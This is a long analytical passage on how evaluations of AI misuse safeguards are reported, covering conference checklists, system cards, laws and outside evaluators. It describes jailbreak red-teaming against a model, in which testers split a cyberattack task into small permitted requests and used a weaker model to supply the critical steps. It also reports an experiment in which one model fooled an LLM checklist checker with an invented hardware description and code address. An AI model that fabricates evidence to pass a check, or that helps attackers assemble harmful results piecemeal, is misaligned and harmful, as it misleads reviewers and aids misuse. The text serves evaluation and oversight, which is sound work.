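Results were more encouraging at ten Nature journals, which made a different checklist compulsory when authors first revised their papers. Reporting improved significantly compared with other journals. Authors at the revision stage have a good chance of publication and a strong reason to do what the editor asks. But the comparison was not randomised and the checklist was different, so it doesn't show which change made the difference.

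### Machine-learning conferences

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers have little time for each paper. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, ran a reproducibility programme that included a checklist for authors. Some reviewers reported that the answers helped them assess submissions, according to *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026). Other conferences adopted the idea, although reviewers' opinions don't show that the papers became easier to reproduce.

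NeurIPS now rejects any paper without a checklist before it reaches reviewers. Under the current instructions, included in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "NA" and add a short justification. Reviewers use the answers as one factor in their evaluation. ICML has similar guidelines, and ICLR has begun to include them. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) object that authors supply all the answers and the checklist does nothing to verify them.

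The best evidence on how carefully authors answer comes from EMNLP, a conference on language technology run under the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). EMNLP published the checklists of its accepted 2025 papers, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 of them. In the main track, they found the following:

- About 45% of the justifications for answering "no" were empty or no longer than ten words.
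- In 15.5% of the checklists, at least one answer contradicted another. For example, authors stated that they had not used or created any data, code or models, then that they had documented them. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of 6%.)
- 53% of authors did not discuss the potential risks of their work.

Word count is a crude measure, because ten words can be enough. Jinnath and Zhao also did not systematically check the "yes" answers against the papers, so the share of false ones is unknown. They did notice that some authors who claimed to have discussed risks cited a section that covered only technical limitations.

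Authors have a reason to answer "yes" to checklist questions. Jinnath and Zhao describe an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may simply merit more "yes" answers, but some authors gave the same answer to every question.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* challenge had coding agents try to reproduce the main claims of the conference's papers, rather than relying on authors' checklist answers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Only 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully.

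The other 88% are not necessarily wrong. Some papers lacked the necessary files, some tests were much smaller than the originals, and independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one finding against a paper because the runtimes they had compared were in different units.

### Language models that check the answers

Comparing every checklist with its paper would take reviewers a lot of time, so some conferences have tried using language models for this. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered NeurIPS authors a tool based on GPT-4 (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). The tool used the paper and each of the 15 checklist answers to suggest improvements. Only the submitting authors saw the results.

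Authors made 234 submissions to the tool. In a survey afterwards, about 70% of respondents found it useful, and about 70% planned to change their paper or answers. But of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccuracy and 14 reported excessive strictness. The tool flagged problems in at least eight of the 15 answers in every submission, so its verdicts are a poor estimate of how many answers were wrong.

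Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could fool the tool. A second model rewrote the justifications up to three times, using the tool's feedback, without any changes to the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In one case the second model invented a description of the hardware, and in another it invented a web address for the code. The tool gave both full marks. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, but a tool that reads only the text still can't confirm that an experiment took place.

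Dong and colleagues went further at STAI-X 2026, a conference that accepted 36 papers subject to a check of their code. For each table or graph, authors stated which command would reproduce it, what result to expect and what they could not share. An AI agent then ran the code where possible, a second agent reviewed the findings, and people decided which problems to raise with the authors.

The agent produced new output for 48 of 133 tables and graphs. Most of the other 85 needed no action, often because the authors had already explained the obstacle, such as private data or a long running time. The reviewers raised 20 problems in ten papers, including missing code and results that did not match. Authors had to resolve these problems before publication. Reviewers eventually closed all 20, though in some cases nobody had fully reproduced the result.

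The authors' statements influenced the agent. When Dong and colleagues repeated the check on the ten papers, the agent requested action in 58.1% of its assessments with the completed checklists and 71.8% with blank ones. The statements may have prevented unnecessary requests or justified ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody had independently established which requests were justified.

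### Mandatory guidelines for tests of defences

Beyer and colleagues want conferences to adopt mandatory guidelines specific to each subfield, such as research on attacks and defences for language models. Organisers would include the requirements in the instructions for reviewers, who would consistently reject papers that did not meet them. Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers are less likely to take general guidelines seriously, because some requirements will be unrealistic or irrelevant to their work.

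The evidence supports separate guidelines for subfields. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists 22 common concerns about evaluations and finds that the ACL checklist covers eight of them and the NeurIPS checklist six. The 15 questions on the 2024 NeurIPS checklist cover error bars and computing resources, but none mentions how many attempts an attacker had, whether anyone adapted the attacks to the defence, or how often the judge was wrong.

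Making the guidelines mandatory is unlikely to be enough. NeurIPS already requires a checklist, and the EMNLP authors filled in theirs, sometimes with answers that made no sense. This and the ARRIVE trial suggest that someone has to read the answers and that bad answers need a consequence. The proposal provides both, since reviewers would read the answers and reject papers with bad ones.

But the threat of rejection could also make authors less honest. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, yet its guidelines warn authors that a "no" on reproducibility "will not be perceived well". For defence evaluations, reviewers could reject papers with missing or false entries but accept "not tested" when the paper limits its claims to what was tested. Rejecting papers for reporting a high attack success rate would encourage authors to test their defences against weaker attacks.

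No study has tested the full proposal. Turner and colleagues could not measure enforcement, and STAI-X had only 36 papers and no comparison group. A large conference could run a trial by giving the new review form to reviewers of a random half of the papers on defences, then having independent assessors count the missing details in the final versions.

### Box-ticking, small groups and outdated methods

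The EMNLP results show that box-ticking is a problem and suggest how to reduce it. Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the submission software refuse empty justifications and disable questions that an earlier answer has made irrelevant, both of which are easy changes. They also recommend a minimum word count, but this is less promising because Goldberg and colleagues showed that a language model can supply convincing text without any change to the paper.

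Checklists would probably work better if they asked for numbers. Authors can answer "Did you report the attempt budget?" with a "yes", but they have to answer "How many attempts did the attacker have for each request?" with a number that a reviewer can compare with the results. They can still lie, but a false number is easier to disprove than a vague assurance.

Another objection is that mandatory guidelines would favour large laboratories, because only they can easily afford the computation that large test sets need. This applies mainly to requiring bigger tests, since reporting the size of a small test takes little time. Small groups would still be at some disadvantage, because narrow claims attract less attention and reviewers may treat every "not tested" as a weakness.

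Guidelines could also keep a poor method in use after researchers have found a better one. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several popular judges, such as those from HarmBench and StrongREJECT. If a review form required those two by name, authors would have to keep using them even after better judges appeared. Organisers can avoid this by asking authors which judge they used and how often it was wrong. They can also revise the form regularly, as the CONSORT group did with its checklist in 2001 and 2010.

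Defences need stricter evaluation because people can't see whether a defence would stop an attack that nobody has tried, as the broken defences for image classifiers showed. Some researchers may doubt this need, and Beyer and colleagues mention that image generators improved rapidly even though researchers criticised the measures used to compare them. But people can judge for themselves whether a picture looks better.

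### Four ways to check a report

Conferences and journals can rely on authors' statements, have editors or reviewers check them, run the code, or approve the plan before the experiment starts. The table compares these methods for defence evaluations.

| Method | Main cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A little of the authors' time | Details that honest authors forgot | False answers, and tests that authors never ran |
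| Editorial checking | Reviewers' or editors' time for every paper | Blank or contradictory answers, and claims that go beyond the reported tests | Invented results, and failed tests that authors left out |
| Artefact review (running the authors' code) | Computing, skilled reviewers and secure handling of attacks | Missing code, software errors and results that do not match | Weak attacks that run correctly, and runs that authors left out |
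| Registered protocol | An extra review before the experiment, and less freedom to change it | Changed measures of success, and planned tests missing from the paper | Trial runs before registration, and invented results |

Artefact review achieves little if authors can ignore it. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four security conferences. Only 40% supplied any code or data, and 44% of what they supplied ran, so about 18% of all the papers had working code. Review by artefact committees made no statistically significant difference. Such reviews are usually optional and come after acceptance, whereas STAI-X would not publish a paper until its authors had resolved every problem.

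The STAI-X method may also be practical for larger conferences. The second round of checks took a median of 22 minutes per paper, though each paper required an average of 13 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Tests of commercial chatbots are harder to repeat, because the company may have changed the model since the original test. Reviewers would then need the chatbot's saved answers as well as the code.

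Of the four methods, only a registered protocol is designed to expose selective reporting, but it fits adaptive attacks poorly because attackers who respond to a defence can't describe every step in advance. They can register the attempt budget, the policy target, the test requests and the stopping rule, and leave the attacks unspecified.

Keita and Homan propose another safeguard, in which an independent service records each run as it happens and signs the record so that authors can't alter it later. They have built such a system, so they have an interest in its adoption. The signed record would reveal changed numbers and some discarded runs, but not runs that authors carried out without the recorder. It also wouldn't show whether an attack was any good.

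A conference with limited resources could require declarations from all authors and ask reviewers to check a few important entries against the paper, such as the attempt budget and the comparison system. It could then run the code for a random sample of papers before acceptance. Authors would not know in advance whether their paper would be chosen, so even a small sample would give them all a reason to answer accurately.

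## Standards bodies, companies and law

Companies usually publish tests of their own defences in system cards, the safety reports that developers release with new models. Conferences can reject a paper, but a system card doesn't need an editor's approval. Standards organisations can still influence what it contains by writing test methods, legislators by making reporting compulsory, and outside evaluators by examining the evidence behind the published figures.

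### What two recent system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September. The two products are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September, with updates until 29 September. The table shows how the safeguard tests in both cards cover the four basic items.

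| Item | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Data diversity | Harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The section with the results gives no number of requests | Difficult conversations based on real use, and jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. The description gives no number of jailbreak prompts |
| Attack diversity | Hours and requests used by outside testers, and an automated attacker limited to 400 calls | A fixed set of prompts, half from an attacker not used in training, and adaptive attackers with different attempt budgets |
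| Policy target | An answer passes if it does not facilitate the requested harm. Over-refusal means declining a benign request | An answer or action passes if OpenAI's safety policies do not disallow it |
| Interaction horizon | Single messages, simulated conversations and agent tasks | Single messages, simulated conversations and agent tasks |

Both cards report more than a single attack success rate, and both include over-refusal. But neither company says why it left out the number of requests, so readers can't tell whether the number is confidential or was omitted by mistake. Anthropic also refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, for much of its method.

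Missing sample sizes make some results hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests (±0.73 percentage points) and Opus 5 to 96.34% (±0.16). If these are ordinary 95% margins, they correspond to about 3,600 independent answers for Fable and 53,000 for Opus. Anthropic may have tested Fable on far fewer requests or calculated the margins differently.

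The policy target explains part of the difference between the two models. Most of the difference comes from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's grader counted such answers as failures because they contained procedural detail, even if they discouraged drug use. A public-health service might count some of them as correct, so it would need separate results for drugs.

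A model can also do worse in longer conversations. In Anthropic's child-safety tests without a system prompt, Fable gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of simulated conversations (with a margin of six points). The conversations used different scenarios from the single requests, so the drop does not measure the effect of length alone, but it does show why a customer should not rely on the 99.90% figure.

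Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which every answer was appropriate, while OpenAI reports the share of individual answers that were safe in its mental-health simulations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a high share of safe answers can still leave many conversations with at least one failure.

The units can also vary within one card. For attacks hidden in documents or websites, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of queries in an internal test. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so their results don't contradict each other. The Gray Swan result is more useful to a customer who expects repeated attacks, because it includes the number of attempts.

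### When a safeguard counts as broken

Anthropic describes the effort behind its cybersecurity tests in unusual detail. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable alone.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one contained only help that its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into small requests that were each permitted. Six of the ten produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got a working attack by using a second, less capable model to supply the critical steps.

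Fable did not fail in these four cases if evaluators judge each answer separately, but if they judge the final result, an attacker succeeded with its help. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results by themselves. Running the weaker model alone, with the same time and testers, would test this.

A second company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. Anthropic also describes changes to its own automated test since the previous report, including removing two tasks, adding seven and using a newer model as the judge. It reran the test on the older models, which makes the comparison with them fairer.

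Company announcements usually leave out this kind of detail. In its announcement of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card says that OpenAI designed its fixed jailbreak prompts to get past earlier models. If the 59% comes from those prompts, part of the improvement is due to how OpenAI chose them. Astra also did better against adaptive attackers that were not used in its training, which is stronger evidence of progress.

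*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar figure for Fable 5. After a jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but the figure doesn't measure how well the model resists other attacks.

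Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is dated 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, finds the same main sections in Anthropic's newer card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but objects that Anthropic does not make clear what result in its biology tests would have triggered stricter safeguards. Without a threshold set in advance, a company can interpret almost any result as acceptable.

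### Results before and after safeguards

A low rate of harmful answers can mean that the safeguards work or that the model doesn't know how to help. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that companies should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards. The first test measures what an attacker could get if every safeguard failed, and the second measures how well the safeguards prevent this.

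Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI found that few companies reported both a model's dangerous capabilities and the results of tests with safeguards. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported only the dangerous capabilities of Claude 3.5, and Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

To show why both results matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry questions that could be relevant to weapons but were harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests.

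| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The compliance rates alone would put o1, Claude and Gemini in the same group. But o1 had more dangerous knowledge, so a successful jailbreak or stolen copy of o1 could do more damage. These models are now old. Bowen and colleagues also had no access to versions without safeguards, so the chemistry scores are only a substitute for a proper test. They stress that their risk thresholds were arbitrary.

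The phrase "without safeguards" can describe two systems. One is a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer every request. The other is the ordinary model, which has had safety training but runs without filters or monitors. OpenAI ran its tests of harmful conversations on the ordinary model without these protections. Such a test can't show what safety training contributes, because the model has already had it. It also can't show how well the finished product resists attacks.

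Anthropic's card contains one useful comparison. On the public website claude.ai, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer falls from 5.33% to 0.47%, while refusals of benign requests rise from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic reports that other production safeguards helped with some of the weaknesses found in long conversations, but the text gives no figure for the improvement.

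Even both results don't tell a company whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to get from test results to a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example works as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps an attacker would need help with.
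2. Paid testers try to get each request answered, and the developer records how many they complete as they spend more time.
3. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, which a separate team measures.
4. The developer combines these times with estimates of how long attackers would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.
5. If the estimated increase in harm is above a set limit, the developer does not release the system.

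After release, testers keep looking for new attacks, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk passes the limit.

This method makes the attempt budget central to the decision. A safeguard that takes an attacker 200 hours to get past might be sufficient if most attackers would give up after 20. But the estimates of how long attackers persist come from expert judgement, and a small error in them could change the decision. The argument by Clymer and colleagues is also limited to large-scale misuse by people with little expertise. A system could satisfy that argument while refusing many harmless requests or turning away people in distress, so the argument can't replace results for those users.

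### Standards and benchmarks

International standards and NIST guidance are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. A company can follow all, some or none of NIST's drafts. Neither ISO nor NIST can fine a company for ignoring a method, but a regulator can accept compliance with a standard as evidence of good practice, and a customer can require it from a supplier. ISO/IEC 42119-8 could therefore have a large effect if lawmakers or buyers adopt it once it is finished.

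MLCommons is instead running tests itself and publishing the results. According to Maple and colleagues, anyone building a benchmark for purchasing decisions, release decisions or reports to regulators must explain why they include or exclude each attack and type of harm, and what they leave uncovered. This would cover most of data diversity and attack diversity. MLCommons also took part in a joint contribution to ISO/IEC 42119-8 on how to publish results responsibly, so its approach to disclosure may influence the standard.

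Such a benchmark can show only how the participating systems perform. All eight systems in the jailbreak benchmark have openly available weights, so outsiders could run them, and the results do not cover the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Under the benchmark's policy, developers could have prevented publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Several of the benchmark's authors work for companies that develop AI models or chips, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Their expertise is useful, but their affiliations are a reason to have people outside the industry check the results.

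### What the law requires

Five recent laws are closely related to this subject. The table describes the EU and California rules as enacted, and New York's RAISE Act as the governor signed it in December 2025 with agreed amendments.

| Law | Start date | Who must comply | What they must provide | Maximum penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 | Providers of the most capable models | Documentation of evaluations and adversarial testing | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
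| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Public safety framework, and a report with each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Public safety framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
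| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | Suicide-prevention protocol, and the number of crisis referrals | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | A protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal users | $15,000 a day |

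The EU rules are the most detailed about testing. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. Their technical documentation must describe the evaluation criteria, metrics and results, and their red-teaming measures. These requirements partly cover attack diversity and the policy target, but the Act does not list the attempt budget, the mix of requests or the length of conversations as separate items.

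Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Companies that sign it agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including how they evaluated it and why they consider the risk acceptable. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can therefore see much more than customers. It can also request further information and test a model itself.

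California's SB 53 makes more information public, but in less detail. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could satisfy these requirements without listing the attacks it tested or the number of attempts. The law's rule on withholding is useful. A developer that removes information to protect trade secrets or public safety must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

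These duties already affect company documents. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the California law and the EU code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is redacted. It has a section on the scope of the redactions, but readers still can't judge whether the company withheld too much.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Before signing the act that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has had to comply with it as of December 2026.

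All three frontier laws concentrate on the largest models and the most severe harms. They do not require a small company that sells a filter such as SampleGuard to report how it tested the filter. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the definition does not cover a chatbot that repeatedly fails individual people in crisis.

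The companion-chatbot laws cover some of those people. California requires operators to publish their suicide-prevention protocol and, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. But a count of referrals is a poor measure of safety. If the number doubles, the chatbot may have become better at noticing distress, gained more users or started sending the helpline number in reply to harmless messages. In the study by Cantor and colleagues, many dangerous answers also came with a referral, which would add to the count. A more useful report would give the number of harmful answers and bare refusals in a fixed set of test conversations, and the rate of unnecessary referrals.

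Governments can also intervene without a reporting law. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company showed the US government the models' capabilities before their June launch and, at the government's request, began with a small group of trusted partners. The export controls on Fable 5 had a more direct effect. Such interventions are fast, but neither creates a general rule about what a company must report, and other developers can't tell from them what evidence would be enough.

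### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator or customer who reads a company's report still depends on what the company chose to test and disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to address this by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. The companies' announcements cover evaluations of their models and safety practices in general, which could include tests of misuse defences.

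In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

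Embedded evaluators could check much of what outsiders can't, such as whether the company left out failed runs. Whether they can check a particular defence depends on the scope of their agreement. If it covers only the risk of a model acting against its developer, for example, a filter for harmful requests may remain unchecked.

In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report and saw examples, left out of the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was able to publish that conclusion, so readers learned the direction of the difference without seeing the examples. An agreement that let a company redact such conclusions would be much less useful.

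Both arrangements are voluntary, and a company can choose its evaluators and stop working with them. Readers therefore need to know who pays the evaluators, what they were not allowed to examine and whether the company removed anything from their findings.

### Protection for other researchers

Many people who find flaws in AI systems have no agreement with the developer. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that the practices for reporting these flaws lag far behind those in software security. They make three proposals:

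- **Standard flaw reports.** Researchers would use a common format and agreed rules of conduct, so that companies could reproduce a problem and decide how urgent it is.
- **Disclosure programmes with legal protection.** Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and give researchers a safe harbour, meaning protection from legal action if they follow the rules.
- **Shared distribution.** A common system would pass reports to everyone who may be affected, because a jailbreak found in one company's model can also work on another's.

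Legal protection for researchers matters because testing a defence may involve requests that a company's terms of use prohibit. A researcher who fears a lawsuit or a blocked account may decide not to test the system or not to report what they find. Companies have a legitimate concern too, since someone looking for weapon instructions could claim to be a researcher. Agreed rules of conduct would help to distinguish researchers from impostors, for example by requiring researchers to report a flaw privately and stop testing once they have demonstrated it.

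Flaw reports can't replace a planned evaluation. Even a hundred reports don't give an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. More reports may only mean that more people were looking. But it would be much easier for the developer to add a flaw to its next test if researchers reported the system version, the number of attempts and the length of the conversation.

### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

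One argument for leaving reporting to developers is that tests become outdated quickly. OpenAI introduced its set of difficult conversations because models had nearly reached the maximum score on older tests, and it dropped two tests of hidden instructions for the same reason. Anthropic replaced its test of online influence campaigns with one that covers subtler requests. If a law had named particular datasets in 2025, both companies might have had to keep using tests that no longer revealed much.

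As with conference guidelines, a rule can avoid this by requiring companies to describe their tests without dictating which tests they use. Updates make these descriptions more important, since both companies warn that scores from different cards may not be comparable. OpenAI corrected some health results on 22 September because it had configured the test wrongly, and it listed the correction in its card's change log. A reporting rule could require such a log without restricting the choice of test.

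Developers also have reason to keep some details private. Tiered disclosure, as in the MLCommons benchmark, deals with most of this problem, but only if someone is entitled to see the withheld details, and under a voluntary system the company decides who that is.

Regulators need reports that they can compare and rely on. Maple and colleagues cite cybersecurity research which found that voluntary disclosures were often incomplete and that formal reporting rules could make them more specific and useful. The differences among the companies that Bowen and colleagues reviewed are consistent with this. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* also describes OpenAI's cards as missing much that appears in Anthropic's. A company that reports less than its competitors currently loses little, and may look safer because it has published fewer failures.

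Under a mandatory rule, penalties for a high attack success rate would encourage easier tests, as with conference papers, so regulators would do better to penalise missing or false entries. Lawyers may also remove anything the law doesn't explicitly require, including the examples and doubts that make a good system card useful. Regulators would need staff who can check the entries against the evidence, because researchers often filled in forms carelessly when nobody checked them.

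Bowen and colleagues want to go beyond publication and give government AI security institutes secure access to models without safeguards, so that the institutes can test companies' claims. This would provide stronger evidence than a reporting form, but it would also create another place from which someone could steal a dangerous model, and few governments have the staff to test every release. It therefore makes most sense for the models that could do the most damage.

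A mandatory minimum for large developers would do more good than harm if it were limited to facts they already have when they finish a test. A company that publicly claims its defence works would have to publish the number and type of requests, the number of attempts allowed, the rule for counting failures and the length of the interaction. It could instead write "not tested" or "withheld" and give a reason. The regulator would receive the withheld results and could penalise false entries. The company could still adopt better tests as they appear.

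Contracts may be more practical for smaller suppliers. A bank buying a filter can require the same information as a condition of purchase, and the supplier would bear the cost only if it wanted the sale. A shared standard such as ISO/IEC 42119-8 could save every buyer from writing its own form.
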